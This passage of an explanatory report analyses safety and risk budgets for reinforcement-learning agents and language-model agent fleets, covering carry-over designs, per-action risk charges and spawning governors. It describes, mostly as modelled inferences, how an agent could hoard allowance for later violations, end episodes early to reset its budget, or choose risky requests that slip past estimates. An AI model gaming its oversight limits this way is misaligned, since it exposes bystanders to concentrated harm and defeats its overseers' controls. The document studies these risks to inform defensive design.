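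Zuo and colleagues give automated anesthesia as a case where this matters, since a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm. If training takes place in a simulator and only the final policy reaches patients, oscillation during training may be harmless. The relevant guarantee is then *last-iterate convergence*, which *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) describes as applying to the policy returned for deployment, not to the policies produced along the way.

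### A finished policy with uneven costs

Even after training has ended, one policy can have low costs in some episodes and high costs in others. The robot's earlier policy, for example, averaged 9 seconds in the aisle per round but sometimes took 30 or 40. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how large this problem is for five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks.

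Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 25. After training, each policy ran for 100 episodes. Across the tasks, the average cost of the 10 highest-cost episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

| Algorithm | Task | Mean cost | Worst-tenth cost | Multiple of budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lagrangian TRPO | PointGoal1 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| Constrained policy optimization | PointGoal1 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
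| Lagrangian PPO | PointGoal1 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | PointButton1 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |
| Lagrangian SAC | PointGoal2 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |

Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so low-cost episodes didn't fully offset the high-cost ones. Constrained policy optimization was the exception, but it earned a reward of only 2.9, while the best algorithms on the same task earned about 25. Offsetting is clearer in another navigation task, PointPush1, where Lagrangian SAC had a mean cost of 8 and a worst-tenth cost of 76. It also earned almost no reward.

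Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint. One added the remaining budget to the agent's state, as Sauté RL does. Another steered the agent away from states likely to lead to cost, a third adjusted the multiplier according to the worst recent episodes, and the fourth predicted the whole range of future costs for each action.

None of the four settings worked on PointGoal1. As the penalties on cost grew stronger, reward fell towards zero while the worst-tenth cost stayed above roughly 130. This is limited evidence against showing the agent its budget, because it comes from one task and each setting was trained only once. But it does show that putting the remaining budget in the state and penalizing overruns isn't always enough to keep a trained agent within budget.

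The simplest explanation for these high-cost episodes is that some layouts of goals and hazards were harder than others. The episodes aren't evidence of hoarding. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated policies that no longer changed and always chose the same action in the same state. Each episode started with a new layout, and no balance carried over from the last. Even the agents that could see their budget got a full one at the start of every episode, so low costs in one episode couldn't offset high costs in a later one.

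Hoarding budget within an episode is also a poor explanation. An agent that successfully saved its budget for a valuable violation would keep its total cost within 25, not incur several times that amount. Tetteh and Fleming also plotted when costs occurred for one policy per task. In the highest-cost navigation episodes, cost built up over long stretches rather than in a late burst.

Results were better in four locomotion tasks, where a simulated body incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it moves too fast. The main method, OQ-SAC, penalizes each action according to the worst quarter of its predicted costs. Its worst-tenth cost was within the budget in every training run on three tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth task, where the remaining run reached 28.3. Lagrangian SAC also kept its worst-tenth cost within the budget on two of the tasks, so this success doesn't depend on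 OQ-SAC.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes can be controlled when a policy can often be both safe and successful. On HalfCheetah, a locomotion task, all of OQ-SAC's test episodes were within budget, and their median reward was high. On PointButton1, only 7 percent of its episodes were safe with high reward. On PointGoal1, with one training run per setting, increasing the number of hazards from one to sixteen raised the cost in the worst tenth of episodes from 41 to 397, although the increase wasn't steady. The evidence doesn't rule out other differences between navigation and locomotion as the explanation.

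Limits on each episode worked better in a study that used a different environment. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents in Craftax, a survival game where acts such as killing a harmless creature counted as violations. They compared fixed penalties, a range of fixed weights, a Lagrangian limit on the average, and a per-episode objective that counted game reward only while the agent stayed within that episode's budget.

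The four methods were indistinguishable on average reward and average violations, but they differed in the worst tenth of episodes. With a budget of one violation and similar average rewards, those episodes averaged 1.04 violations under the per-episode objective, 1.14 under the Lagrangian limit and 2.20 under fixed weights.

The per-episode agent's advantage might have come from seeing its running totals, so Singh and colleagues gave the same information to agents trained with fixed weights. They attribute the difference to the objective rather than to what the agents could see. This matches the earlier finding that Sauté agents shown their remaining budget still exceeded it when there was no penalty for doing so.

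The approach may have worked in Craftax because the agent could often avoid violations and still do well, for example by growing plants for food instead of killing animals. The navigation robots, by contrast, seldom found a route that was both safe and rewarding.

### An agent that carries a balance forward

Some learning algorithms are designed to save budget across episodes. In *conservative exploration*, which Efroni and colleagues discuss as related work, an algorithm must always perform nearly as well as a known baseline policy. It first follows the baseline to build up a budget, then uses that budget to try actions that might turn out worse. Because the designers wrote this fixed rule, it doesn't show that an agent would learn to save by itself.

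Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, give the agent a balance that could make saving worthwhile. They study tasks that never reset and have a limit on long-run average cost. Suppose the delivery robot works continuously and may spend an average of one second per minute in the aisle. The added state $z$ is the aisle time it has used minus the aisle time it has been allowed so far. This has the opposite sign from the remaining budget in Sauté RL, so a positive $z$ is a deficit and a negative $z$ is a surplus. After an hour in the corridor, $z$ is −60 seconds.

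The agent's reward for each step becomes

$$\tilde r = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z'), \qquad \Phi(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \leq 0 \\ \Lambda x^2/(2W) & 0 < x \leq W \\ \Lambda(x - W/2) & x > W \end{cases}$$

where $z'$ is the next value of $z$, and $\Lambda$ and $W$ are constants that set how steep the penalty is. For a ten-hour shift of one-second steps, the paper's formulas give $W \approx 190$ and $\Lambda = 120$ for this robot. The original reward is at most 1 per step.

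| $z$ before | $z$ after | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −60 | −59 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 11 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 201 | 120 |

Since $\Phi$ is zero whenever $z$ is negative, the robot can draw down its surplus without penalty. After its hour in the corridor, it could spend about a minute among the forklifts before the penalty began. Building the surplus earns no bonus, since the penalty term stays at zero when $z$ falls from −59 to −60. The surplus is useful only for the violations it lets the robot commit later, which makes it an instrumental resource in the same sense as an episode's remaining budget. This is an inference from the formulas, and Yu and colleagues do not report it.

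However, their algorithm would be poor at long-term hoarding. It plans in blocks of $\sqrt{T}$ steps, where $T$ is the total number of steps, and gives no value to anything after the block ends. In the ten-hour shift, each block lasts about three minutes. The robot might stay out of the aisle for a minute to use the time later in the same block, but it wouldn't plan to save for the next hour. Because $z$ carries over between blocks, it could still spend any surplus from earlier blocks. An algorithm that planned further ahead with the same reward could have a reason to save for much longer.

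Yu and colleagues prove that both regret and total violation grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their violation measure is a signed sum of actual costs relative to the limit, so restraint at one time can offset excess at another. In ten simulations of 32,000 steps each, regret and total violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps. These totals can't show whether the agent ever kept its costs down so that it could incur more later. To test this, a researcher could start the same trained agent with $z$ at −60 and at 0, and vary whether a valuable crossing lies ahead within the planning block.

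## Budgets that reset, carry over or last a lifetime

The delivery robot can save unused aisle time for later rounds only if its engineers allow it. Under an *episodic budget*, the allowance returns to ten seconds at the start of each round and any leftover disappears. A *cumulative budget* covers many rounds, or the robot's whole deployment. Designs with *carry-over* fall in between, adding unused time to the next round's allowance.

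### Five designs

Suppose a designer allows $B$ units of cost per episode, on average, for $K$ episodes.

- **Reset.** The balance returns to $B$ at the start of every episode.
- **Full carry-over.** Each new episode adds $B$ to whatever is left.
- **Carry-over with a ceiling.** Each new episode adds $B$, but the balance can't rise above a maximum of $M$.
- **Rolling window.** The total cost over any $L$ consecutive steps can't exceed $B$, so a unit becomes available again $L$ steps after the agent uses it.
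- **Lifetime budget.** The agent starts with $KB$ units and never receives more.

The first three follow the same formula. If the agent ends an episode with balance $b$, it starts the next one with

$$b' = \min(M,\; b + B)$$

A reset is the case where $M = B$, and full carry-over is the case with no ceiling.

| Design | How long saving can continue | Largest burst | Near expiry | Most total cost in $K$ episodes |
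| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reset | To the end of the episode | $B$ in an episode, $2B$ across a boundary | Any violation that pays is worth committing | $KB$ |
| Full carry-over | To the end of deployment | $kB$ in episode $k$ | No rush until the last episode | $KB$ |
| Ceiling of $M$ | Until the balance is full | $M$ in an episode, $M + B$ across a boundary | A rush if the next top-up would overflow | $KB$ |
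| Rolling window | Indefinitely, but never more than $B$ | $B$ in any $L$ steps | Unused budget doesn't expire | $KB$, if $L$ is one episode |
| Lifetime | To the end of deployment | All $KB$ at once | No rush until deployment ends | $KB$ |

All five designs allow the same total, so they differ only in when the agent can use it. A reset still lets the robot stay in the aisle for twenty seconds without a break, using the last ten seconds of one round and the first ten of the next. Only the rolling window prevents this.

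Full carry-over and a lifetime budget also differ early on. An agent with carry-over has to save up unused budget before it can incur a large cost at once, while an agent with a lifetime budget can use all of it in the first episode.

### Ten episodes with one unit each

We can use the ten-step model, in which each violation earns a random reward between 0 and 1, to see how much an agent gains from a budget that covers a longer period. With a budget of one unit that resets every ten steps, the agent earns 0.861 per episode, or 8.61 over ten episodes, and never commits more than one violation in an episode.

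If the agent instead gets all ten units at the start and can use them at any time in the 100 steps, the earlier recursion for several units gives $V(100,10) \approx 9.34$, about 8 percent more than with resets. On the first step, the agent refuses any violation worth less than about 0.89, compared with 0.850 when it has one unit that expires in ten steps.

An agent that could see all 100 rewards in advance would take the ten largest. The $j$-th largest of 100 uniform draws averages $(101-j)/101$, so it would earn

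$$\sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{101-j}{101} = 9.46$$

The pooled budget therefore gets within 0.12 of perfect foresight. Bray proves that, for uniform rewards, this gap is never more than $\log(n+1)/8$, which is 0.58 for 100 steps. The proof uses a simpler policy, which accepts a violation if its reward exceeds 1 minus the ratio of units left to steps left. Bray's formula for the reward lost at each decision implies that this policy earns 9.31 here, so an agent can benefit from pooling with a very simple policy.

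| Budget | Mean reward over 100 steps | Most violations allowed in one episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One unit, reset every ten steps | 8.61 | 1 |
| Ten units in one pool, simple policy | 9.31 | 10 |
| Ten units in one pool, optimal policy | 9.34 | 10 |
| Ten units in one pool, perfect foresight | 9.46 | 10 |

A pool permits ten violations in a row, but the simple policy is unlikely to produce them. It accepts with probability equal to the units left divided by the steps left, which amounts to picking ten of the 100 steps at random. Any given episode therefore has no violations 33 percent of the time, one 41 percent, two 20 percent, and three or more 6 percent. The chance that all ten fall in a particular episode is about one in 17 trillion.

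This depends on every episode offering the same range of rewards. Suppose violations in the seventh episode earn between 1 and 2, and the agent knows this from the start. With a pool, it should commit no violations for six episodes and then ten in ten steps, for an average reward of 15. With resets, it would earn 9.61 and still commit only one violation in that episode. If the seventh episode is the day the aisle is most crowded, the pool lets the robot commit all ten violations that day.

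Carry-over gives the agent part of the benefit of pooling. With two ten-step episodes and one new unit in each, an agent that uses its first unit in the first episode will earn 0.861 in the second. If it keeps the unit, it will have two in the second episode and earn 1.636. The unit is therefore worth 0.775 at the end of the first episode, which raises the agent's threshold on that episode's last step from 0 to 0.775. The agent's total over both episodes is 1.760, compared with 1.722 for resets and 1.790 for a pool of two units over 20 steps. The agent carries its unit over in about 19 percent of cases, and it may then commit two violations in the second episode.

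A ceiling removes this incentive once the balance is full. If the agent holds $M$ units on the last step of an episode, it can use up to $B$ of them and the next top-up will still restore the balance to $M$. It can therefore accept any violation that increases its reward, just as it would before a reset.

A rolling window is stricter than a reset. If any ten consecutive steps may contain at most one violation, each violation blocks the next nine steps. Let $r$ be the number of blocked steps and $g$ the average reward per step in the long run. Accepting a violation costs the agent $r$ steps of earning, so its threshold should be $\theta = rg$. It waits $1/(1-\theta)$ steps on average for a violation above the threshold, and those violations earn $(1+\theta)/2$ on average, so

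$$g = \frac{(1+\theta)/2}{r + 1/(1-\theta)}, \qquad \theta = \frac{r + 1 - \sqrt{2r+1}}{r}$$

With $r = 9$, the threshold is 0.63 and the agent earns 0.70 per ten steps. That is about a fifth less than with resets, because waiting for a good violation also delays the return of its unit of budget.

All these figures assume the agent values reward in later episodes. Many training methods count no reward after an episode ends. An agent trained that way should treat its leftover budget as worthless on the last step, even if the rules carry it over. Carry-over would then give it no reason to save, but any unused units would still allow a larger burst later.

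### Spending before the budget expires

Many US federal agencies lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the fiscal year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that federal procurement spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Information technology projects bought at the end of the year also had substantially lower quality ratings.

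The ten-step model with resets would predict this drop in quality. Violations earn 0.925 on average when the agent accepts them on the first step, but only 0.5 when it accepts them on the last. But the model doesn't produce a rush of violations at the end, because the agent has usually found something good enough by then. It commits a violation on the first step in 15 percent of episodes and on the last step in only 5.8 percent.

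A safety buffer could produce a late burst of violations. Suppose the agent has two units, and in 20 percent of episodes an accident uses one of them during the first nine steps. Under an almost-sure constraint, the agent has to keep one unit in reserve until the danger has passed. In the other 80 percent of episodes, that unit is left for the last step, and the agent will use it on whatever is available, so the last step has a violation in at least 80 percent of episodes. This suggests that a late burst is better evidence of a buffer released at the deadline than of hoarding for a better opportunity, at least when opportunities arrive at a steady rate.

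*Budgets as dynamic gatekeepers* makes a related argument about health care. It models physicians who control access to care under a fixed budget to show how such budgets control costs but also encourage departments to use up what they have before the year ends. It also discusses ways to weaken that incentive. Liebman and Mahoney analyze one of these, letting agencies roll unused funds over into the next year.

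A trained agent differs from a government official in several ways. An official may spend leftover money to avoid a smaller budget next year. The agent has that motive only if its next budget depends on how much of the last one it used and its training rewards planning that far ahead. An official can also look for something to buy, whereas the robot has to wait for a crossing that saves time. Unspent public money may mean that a need went unmet, but unspent safety budget usually means that less went wrong. A government might therefore adopt rollover to improve its purchases, but rollover in a safety budget would let the agent save up for violations that earn more reward.

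### Banking and borrowing

Pollution permits are closer to a safety budget, since each permit allows a fixed amount of harm. A firm that *banks* permits emits less now to emit more later, as an agent with carry-over can. A firm that *borrows* uses future permits early. Of this report's five designs, only a lifetime budget allows borrowing. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, point out that people often recommended banking to control pollution, although nobody had studied whether it was efficient. They used optimal control, a method for finding the best course of action over time, to study when firms have an incentive to bank or borrow.

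A two-year example shows how the incentive can go either way. Suppose a firm receives five permits a year, and each extra ton it emits saves it $10 - e$ dollars in cleanup costs, where $e$ is the number of tons it has already emitted that year. It values savings in the second year at 90 percent of savings in the first. If it can bank and borrow freely, it will choose $e_1$ and $e_2$ so that the last ton is worth the same in both years:

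$$10 - e_1 = 0.9\,(10 - e_2), \qquad e_1 + e_2 = 10$$

The solution is 5.26 tons in the first year and 4.74 in the second, so the firm borrows. If it may bank but not borrow, it emits five tons each year. If cleanup becomes more expensive, so that a ton in the second year saves $12 - e$ dollars, the firm emits 4.32 tons in the first year and banks the rest.

An agent with a lifetime budget must also choose when to spend it. It should spend early if it discounts reward and its opportunities stay the same, but it may do better to save if its opportunities will improve. Allowing carry-over but not borrowing prevents an agent from moving spending to earlier periods, but still lets it save for later ones, which leads to hoarding.

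Unlike the agent, a firm that runs out of permits can buy more, and every firm can see from the market price what a permit is worth. The agent has to learn the value of its budget from experience. Timing also matters less for pollutants that build up slowly, since a ton this year may do about as much damage as a ton next year. But if the robot saves up a year of aisle time and uses it in one afternoon, forklift drivers face the whole year's risk that afternoon.

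### A running account as a reward for restraint

Carry-over can also be a deliberate bargain, in which a principal tolerates some bad decisions later in return for good ones now. *Repeated delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2020) studies a principal who relies on an agent to judge projects. In each period, the principal either freezes all projects or lets the agent decide. Each project is good with a fixed probability and bad otherwise. The principal would rather do nothing than adopt a bad project, but the agent wants to adopt every project.

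If the principal delegated every decision, the agent would approve every project. The principal therefore rewards the agent for turning down bad projects today by allowing some bad ones later. Lipnowski and Ramos show that the best achievable arrangements follow a "Dynamic Capital Budget", which has two regimes. The principal can't promise to keep rewarding the agent forever, so the agent inevitably loses autonomy over time. In the later, more conservative regime, the organization earns less revenue but gets a higher yield.

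A safety budget with carry-over gives the robot a similar trade-off, because staying out of the aisle today allows it more time there tomorrow. An agent that shows restraint early in a deployment may therefore be saving budget for later violations that the rules already permit, so its early restraint doesn't necessarily mean it will stay restrained.

The economic result depends on each side anticipating the other, so it doesn't apply to most trained agents. A designer can write the carry-over rule into software, which looks like the lasting promise that the principal can't make, but the designer can also change the software. If engineers would cancel any alarmingly large balance, an agent that understood this would have less reason to save. An agent trained only under the fixed rule wouldn't have learned to expect the cancellation, and might keep saving for a violation it would never be allowed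 to commit. The principal also freezes projects strategically, whereas the robot's budget falls by the same amount regardless of who is watching.

### When there is no natural episode

All of these designs except the lifetime budget need a unit of time, such as an episode or a window. In a simulator, the designer ends an episode and resets everything, but many real systems never stop like this. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that resetting a live production system can cause costly disruptions, and develops theory for constrained learning in tasks that continue without resets. For a language-model agent that manages an office's orders all year, a budget could apply to each day, task or conversation, but none of these is clearly the right unit.

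The choice matters because a budget that resets limits each round but not the total. A robot allowed ten seconds of aisle time per ten-minute round may spend 24 minutes a day among the forklifts if it works around the clock. That adds up to 146 hours a year without exceeding the budget in any round.

A lifetime budget limits total cost, but an agent that keeps incurring cost at any steady rate will eventually run out. The designer then has to keep the robot out of the aisle permanently or grant it more time. If the designer grants more each time the budget runs out, the lifetime budget becomes a series of resets at irregular intervals, and the agent gets the next reset sooner by incurring cost faster.

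Discounting doesn't solve the problem either. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that a discounted safety budget penalizes later violations less. For a task that never ends, this turns a limit on total cost into something closer to a limit on its rate. With a safety discount of $\gamma_c$, a constant cost of $c$ per step adds up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_c^t\, c = \frac{c}{1-\gamma_c}$$

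With $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and a budget of 10, the robot can incur a cost of 0.1 per step forever. That is six seconds in the aisle every minute, six times what the budget of ten seconds per round allows.

Another approach is to limit each step according to the remaining budget and time. Tomashevskiy does this for episodes with a known end, also using information about current conditions to decide which actions the agent may take. When the end is uncertain, underestimating the remaining time makes the budget available too early. For example, 10 units shared equally over 100 steps would allow 0.1 units per step, but if the estimate were only 10 steps, the limit would be 1 unit per step.

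*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) extends per-step limits to agents that keep learning while their surroundings change. The method compares how fast conditions are expected to change with how fast the agent can adapt, and becomes more conservative if the agent may not keep up. Its guarantee assumes that each per-step limit is a valid share of the remaining budget and that the agent always has a safe action or fallback. Someone must still decide what period the budget covers before the system can divide it.

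### Agents that can end their own episodes

The problem is worse if the agent can influence when an episode ends. Suppose the robot's round ends when it returns to the depot, and its aisle time then resets. It could use its ten seconds, drive back early and receive ten more without exceeding its budget in any single round.

The rolling-window formula also shows how much this could be worth. Suppose the agent in the ten-step model can end an episode at any time, and returning to the start takes two steps. After each violation, it now loses only $r = 2$ steps before it has a new unit of budget. Its best threshold is 0.38, and it earns about 19 over 100 steps, compared with 8.61 when episodes have a fixed length. It commits about 28 violations, although the designer expected at most ten. If resets took no time, the agent would accept every violation it met and earn 50.

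With full carry-over, an agent could build up a large balance by ending many short episodes without violations. If each return to the depot adds ten seconds to the balance, thirty quick returns would add five minutes. A ceiling on the balance limits how much the agent can spend at once, but not how often it can refill.

These are inferences from the rules and the model, not reports of what trained agents have done. They also apply only to agents that have learned to value what happens after a reset. If training counts no reward beyond the end of the episode, ending early only forfeits the rest of the episode's reward. The incentive appears when training covers a whole shift and the agent can return to the depot during it. It could also appear in a language-model agent that works towards one goal across several sessions, if each session brings a new allowance and the agent can decide when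 to start the next one.

A designer can remove this incentive by tying resets to something the agent doesn't control, such as a clock. The robot would then get ten seconds every ten minutes, no matter how often it visited the depot. But if unused budget carried over in full, a robot that stood idle overnight would start the morning with a large balance, so a clock works better with a cap on the balance or a rolling window. Tying the allowance to completed work instead would avoid rewarding idleness, but the agent might split one delivery into several smaller ones to earn more.

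To find out whether a trained agent has learned to end episodes to reset its budget, a researcher could change the balance it observes mid-round, while there are still deliveries to make. If the agent returns to the depot more often with an empty balance than with a full one, it may be doing so to get a new allowance. But it may also return because an empty balance leaves it with fewer profitable things to do. The researcher should therefore repeat the test after telling the agent that returning to the depot no longer restores its budget and training it to expect this. If the early returns stop, the agent was making them to refill its balance.

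## Risk budgets for AI agents that act in the world

Language-model agents can place orders, issue refunds, delete records and deploy code, and some of these actions are not fully reversible. Several 2026 papers propose giving such agents a total risk allowance that shrinks with each consequential action. The allowance works much like the delivery robot's aisle time, except that a separate program usually tracks the balance and decides how much each action deducts. Whether an agent can gain by saving its allowance depends on these arrangements, whether it knows its balance, and what happens to any unused allowance.

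### One account for fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler begin with a failure that limits on single actions can't prevent. A company runs fifty purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000, and tolerates $250,000 of total exposure per trading day. A supplier's price alert then gives every agent good reason to buy at once. Each order is within its limit, but the total far exceeds the exposure the company tolerates.

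Their irreversibility budget charges each action for its *residual loss*, meaning what the company would still lose after cancelling, recovering or refunding whatever it can. Since this loss is uncertain, the charge $c_\gamma$ for an action $e$ is a high percentile of the possible losses:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\text{residual loss of } e \leq c_\gamma(e)\right) = \gamma$$

In the simulation, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the company recovers 75 percent of an order's value on average. The charge is 52 percent of the order's value, so a $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget, but the average loss is only $3,750.

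The accounts are nested. Each agent has one, and so do the workflow it belongs to and the *tenant*, the customer that owns the whole fleet. The agents send their proposals to a runtime, the software that carries them out, which works as follows:

1. It identifies the type of action from the tool and the request, ignoring any label the agent supplies, and looks up the charge. If it can't identify the type, it uses the most expensive one that matches.
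2. It checks that the charge fits within all three accounts.
3. It reserves the amount in all three at once, so that two agents can't spend the same allowance.
4. It confirms the charge when the action goes through, or returns it if the agent cancels or the company successfully reverses the action.

If the charge doesn't fit, the runtime denies the action or refers it to someone who can approve it from a separate allowance.

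Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a trading day of 1,000 time steps, including a burst of 50 steps in which each agent was a hundred times as likely as usual to propose a purchase. They ran the simulation 300 times and compared per-action limits with the shared budget.

| Agents | Average exposure with per-action limits | Average exposure with the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | within tolerance | about 0.48 times tolerance |
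| 50 | 2.4 times tolerance | about 0.48 times tolerance |
| 200 | 9.7 times tolerance | about 0.48 times tolerance |
| 1,000 | 48 times tolerance | about 0.48 times tolerance |

With fifty agents, the per-action limits failed in all 300 runs, while the budget failed in none. Each dollar of orders draws about $0.52 from the budget, so a full account of $250,000 covers about $481,000 of orders. Those orders lose a quarter of their value on average, or about $120,000, which is 0.48 of the full account.

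The budget allowed all the ordinary purchases before the burst but only 14 percent of those during it. Once the agents had used up the budget, ordinary work also stopped until the next replenishment. Letting a human authority approve up to 50 more actions per window brought work after the burst back to 93 percent and added $75,000 in approved exposure.

How often the budget refills also matters. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler spread a campaign of harmful purchases over three windows, a budget that reset in each window let 72 percent of it through. A single budget for the whole period either shut down the work or made no difference. They also tested a fair-share rule that limits any one principal, such as an agent, to 5 percent of the budget. Under this rule, a colluding group could move $200,000 in value, down from $459,000.

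The results depend heavily on the charges. When the runtime charged half the correct price, exposure went over the tolerance in 32 percent of runs. This is roughly as expected, because at half price the budget covers $962,000 of orders, and their average loss of about $240,000 is close to the limit. Charging four times the correct price was safe but allowed only 5 percent of the proposed value.

Charges that are correct on average can also fail. In another test, the event that set off the burst also cut the recovery rate from 75 to 25 percent, which tripled the average loss on each order. With the charges unchanged, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 59 percent of runs. Raising the charges five steps into the burst reduced this only to 39 percent, and raising them ten steps in was no better than leaving them unchanged.

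### Saving from a shared account

The simulated agents propose purchases at random, so none of them could learn to save. Agents that planned ahead might save within a window, but sharing an account changes their incentive to save, because other agents can use whatever one leaves unspent.

The ten-step model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose two agents share the single unit of budget. At each step one of them, chosen at random, can commit a violation with a reward between 0 and 1, and each cares only about its own reward. Let $W(n)$ be what each expects with $n$ steps left and the unit unspent, and write $w$ for $W(n-1)$. Half the time the offer is the agent's own, worth $(1+w^2)/2$ as before. The other half, the second agent refuses with probability $w$, which leaves the first agent with $w$. So

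$$W(n) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1+w^2}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,w^2 = \frac{1+3w^2}{4}, \qquad W(0) = 0$$

The threshold on the first step is then 0.333, compared with 0.850 for an agent that has the unit to itself. With fifty agents it drops to 0.010, so they accept almost any use of the unit. If the fleet were trained to maximize total reward instead, the agents would all wait for the best use of the unit, and the threshold would return to 0.850.

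A shared account therefore discourages hoarding by agents that look after their own tasks, but not by a fleet that works as a team. Giving each agent a reserved share would restore its reason to save. The fair-share rule doesn't quite do this, since 5 percent is a maximum and twenty agents could still use up everything. (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also use the word "hoarding", but for one principal tying up allowance that others need.)

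The runtime can raise the percentile it uses for charges as the remaining budget falls, which could also encourage saving. With the simulation's recovery rates, moving from the 95th to the 99th percentile would raise the charge for a $15,000 order from $7,800 to about $9,650. An agent planning a large purchase would therefore have a reason to keep its balance high until then.

### Why late actions aren't evidence of hoarding

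Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also studied 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks for tool-using agents, τ-bench and AgentDojo. Actions with outside effects, such as payments, refunds and deletions, made up 22 percent of tool calls. For a single agent, these actions were typically sparse and came towards the end of the run.

Both hoarding and ordinary work would produce this pattern. An agent that handles refunds has to find the order and read the refund policy before it can pay anyone. The telephone booking system that delayed its keypad requests may have been waiting for information too. These benchmarks also don't give agents a risk allowance, so the agents had nothing to hoard.

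Mohammadi and Bindschaedler instead use the records to check whether agents in the same situation tend to act alike. They find that agents do, with the task largely determining which outside effect occurs regardless of which agent performs it. This supports the simulation's assumption that one event can set off many agents. To find hoarding in such records, a researcher would need runs in which an agent with a limited allowance turned down a profitable risky action that it was already in a position to take.

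### Charging when the agent gets authority

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) studies agents that create other agents. An agent asked to repair a live service might create helpers to diagnose the fault and draft fixes, and those helpers might create their own. Most work in a sandbox, an isolated copy from which they can't cause the specified harm. Eventually one asks for permission to deploy its fix.

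Under *progressive risk vesting*, creating a helper uses computing power but no risk allowance. A program called the governor holds the allowance and deducts from it only when it grants a helper the authority to do something irreversible. If the governor rejects the request, or the helper cancels before it receives the authority, the balance stays the same. A retry after the helper has received the authority requires a new deduction.

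Let $H_i$ be the event that the $i$-th grant of authority leads to a catastrophe, as the operator defines it. Let $\mathcal{F}_{i-1}$ be everything the governor could observe before that grant, including how the parent agent chose the request. The governor sets a charge $a_i$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(H_i \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1}) \leq a_i$$

and keeps the sum of all charges within a total allowance $\delta$. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

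$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\bigcup_i H_i\Big) \leq \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \mathbb{P}(H_i \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1})\Big] \leq \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i a_i\Big] \leq \delta$$

The first step adds up the separate risks, as Ono and Williams's planner does. This doesn't require the helpers to fail independently, or anyone to know in advance how many there will be.

The condition on how the parent chose the request is hard to meet. In Wang's example, half of all candidate requests are harmless and the other half cause harm with probability $2r$. An estimate of $r$ for every request is right on average. But if the parent submits only requests from the dangerous half, each has a risk of $2r$. With an allowance of 0.05 and $r = 0.01$, the governor would approve five requests, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be up to 10 percent instead of 5 percent.

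An agent that saves its risk allowance is also choosing which requests to submit. Saving can concentrate harm if the agent waits for the most rewarding requests and these are riskier than they look. Risk estimates based on all requests will then be too low for the ones it submits. If the estimates account for this selection, saving can't push the chance of catastrophe above $\delta$. It can still affect which catastrophe the agent risks, because the bound doesn't depend on severity.

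### What delayed charging is worth

Wang compares this scheme with one that charges for each helper when it is created and never refunds the charge. If the charges and approval rules are otherwise the same, delayed charging permits every plan that the other scheme does, because the helpers that receive authority are a subset of those created. The best result achievable with delayed charging is therefore at least as good.

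In a synthetic experiment, Wang had a parent agent create several candidates, score them with some error and give authority to the one with the highest score. The allowance was 0.05 and each charge was 0.01. When every candidate incurred a charge, the parent could create at most five. When only the chosen candidate incurred one, the best number to create was fourteen, and the average net benefit was 5.75 percent higher over 100,000 test episodes.

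This benefit is an *option value*, the value of seeing more possibilities before committing, and a hoarding agent exploits it too. In the ten-step model, observing a possible violation uses no budget, and the agent uses its unit only when it accepts one. If observing a violation used up the unit, the agent would see only the first, and its average reward would be 0.5 instead of 0.861. Delayed charging therefore helps an agent choose better actions, but whether that benefits anyone else depends on how well the charge covers the harm.

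The experiment doesn't test saving over time, though, because each episode ends after one grant of authority, when the parent still has four fifths of its allowance left. An agent would have to consider saving only if an earlier request might leave too little allowance for a later one.

Wang also shows why the governor needs a firm limit on the total. Suppose each agent with authority causes a catastrophe with probability 0.005 and can pass authority on to others. If each agent passes it on 0.6 times on average, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the resulting tree of agents is 1.2 percent. At an average of 1.4 times, the chance is 51.9 percent, and making each agent 500 times safer lowers it only to 51.1 percent, because the tree may grow forever. This model assumes independent failures and no limit on the tree's size, so it isn't a forecast for real systems. The governor limits the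 tree's growth by tracking the remaining allowance and granting no more authority once it runs out.

### Charges that depend on the action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. The system compares each action with a safe alternative, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out. It estimates how much more loss the real action could cause and sets that amount aside from a fixed budget. If the actual loss is lower, the difference doesn't immediately return to the budget.

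Chen recorded the actions that three language models proposed in 360 runs of four database scenarios, then replayed them under different budgets. At budgets up to 5,500 units, the runtime allowed no action that carried a charge. At 6,250 it allowed some changes to records but no destructive actions. At both 6,500 and 8,000 it allowed a destructive action in 53.3 percent of the runs.

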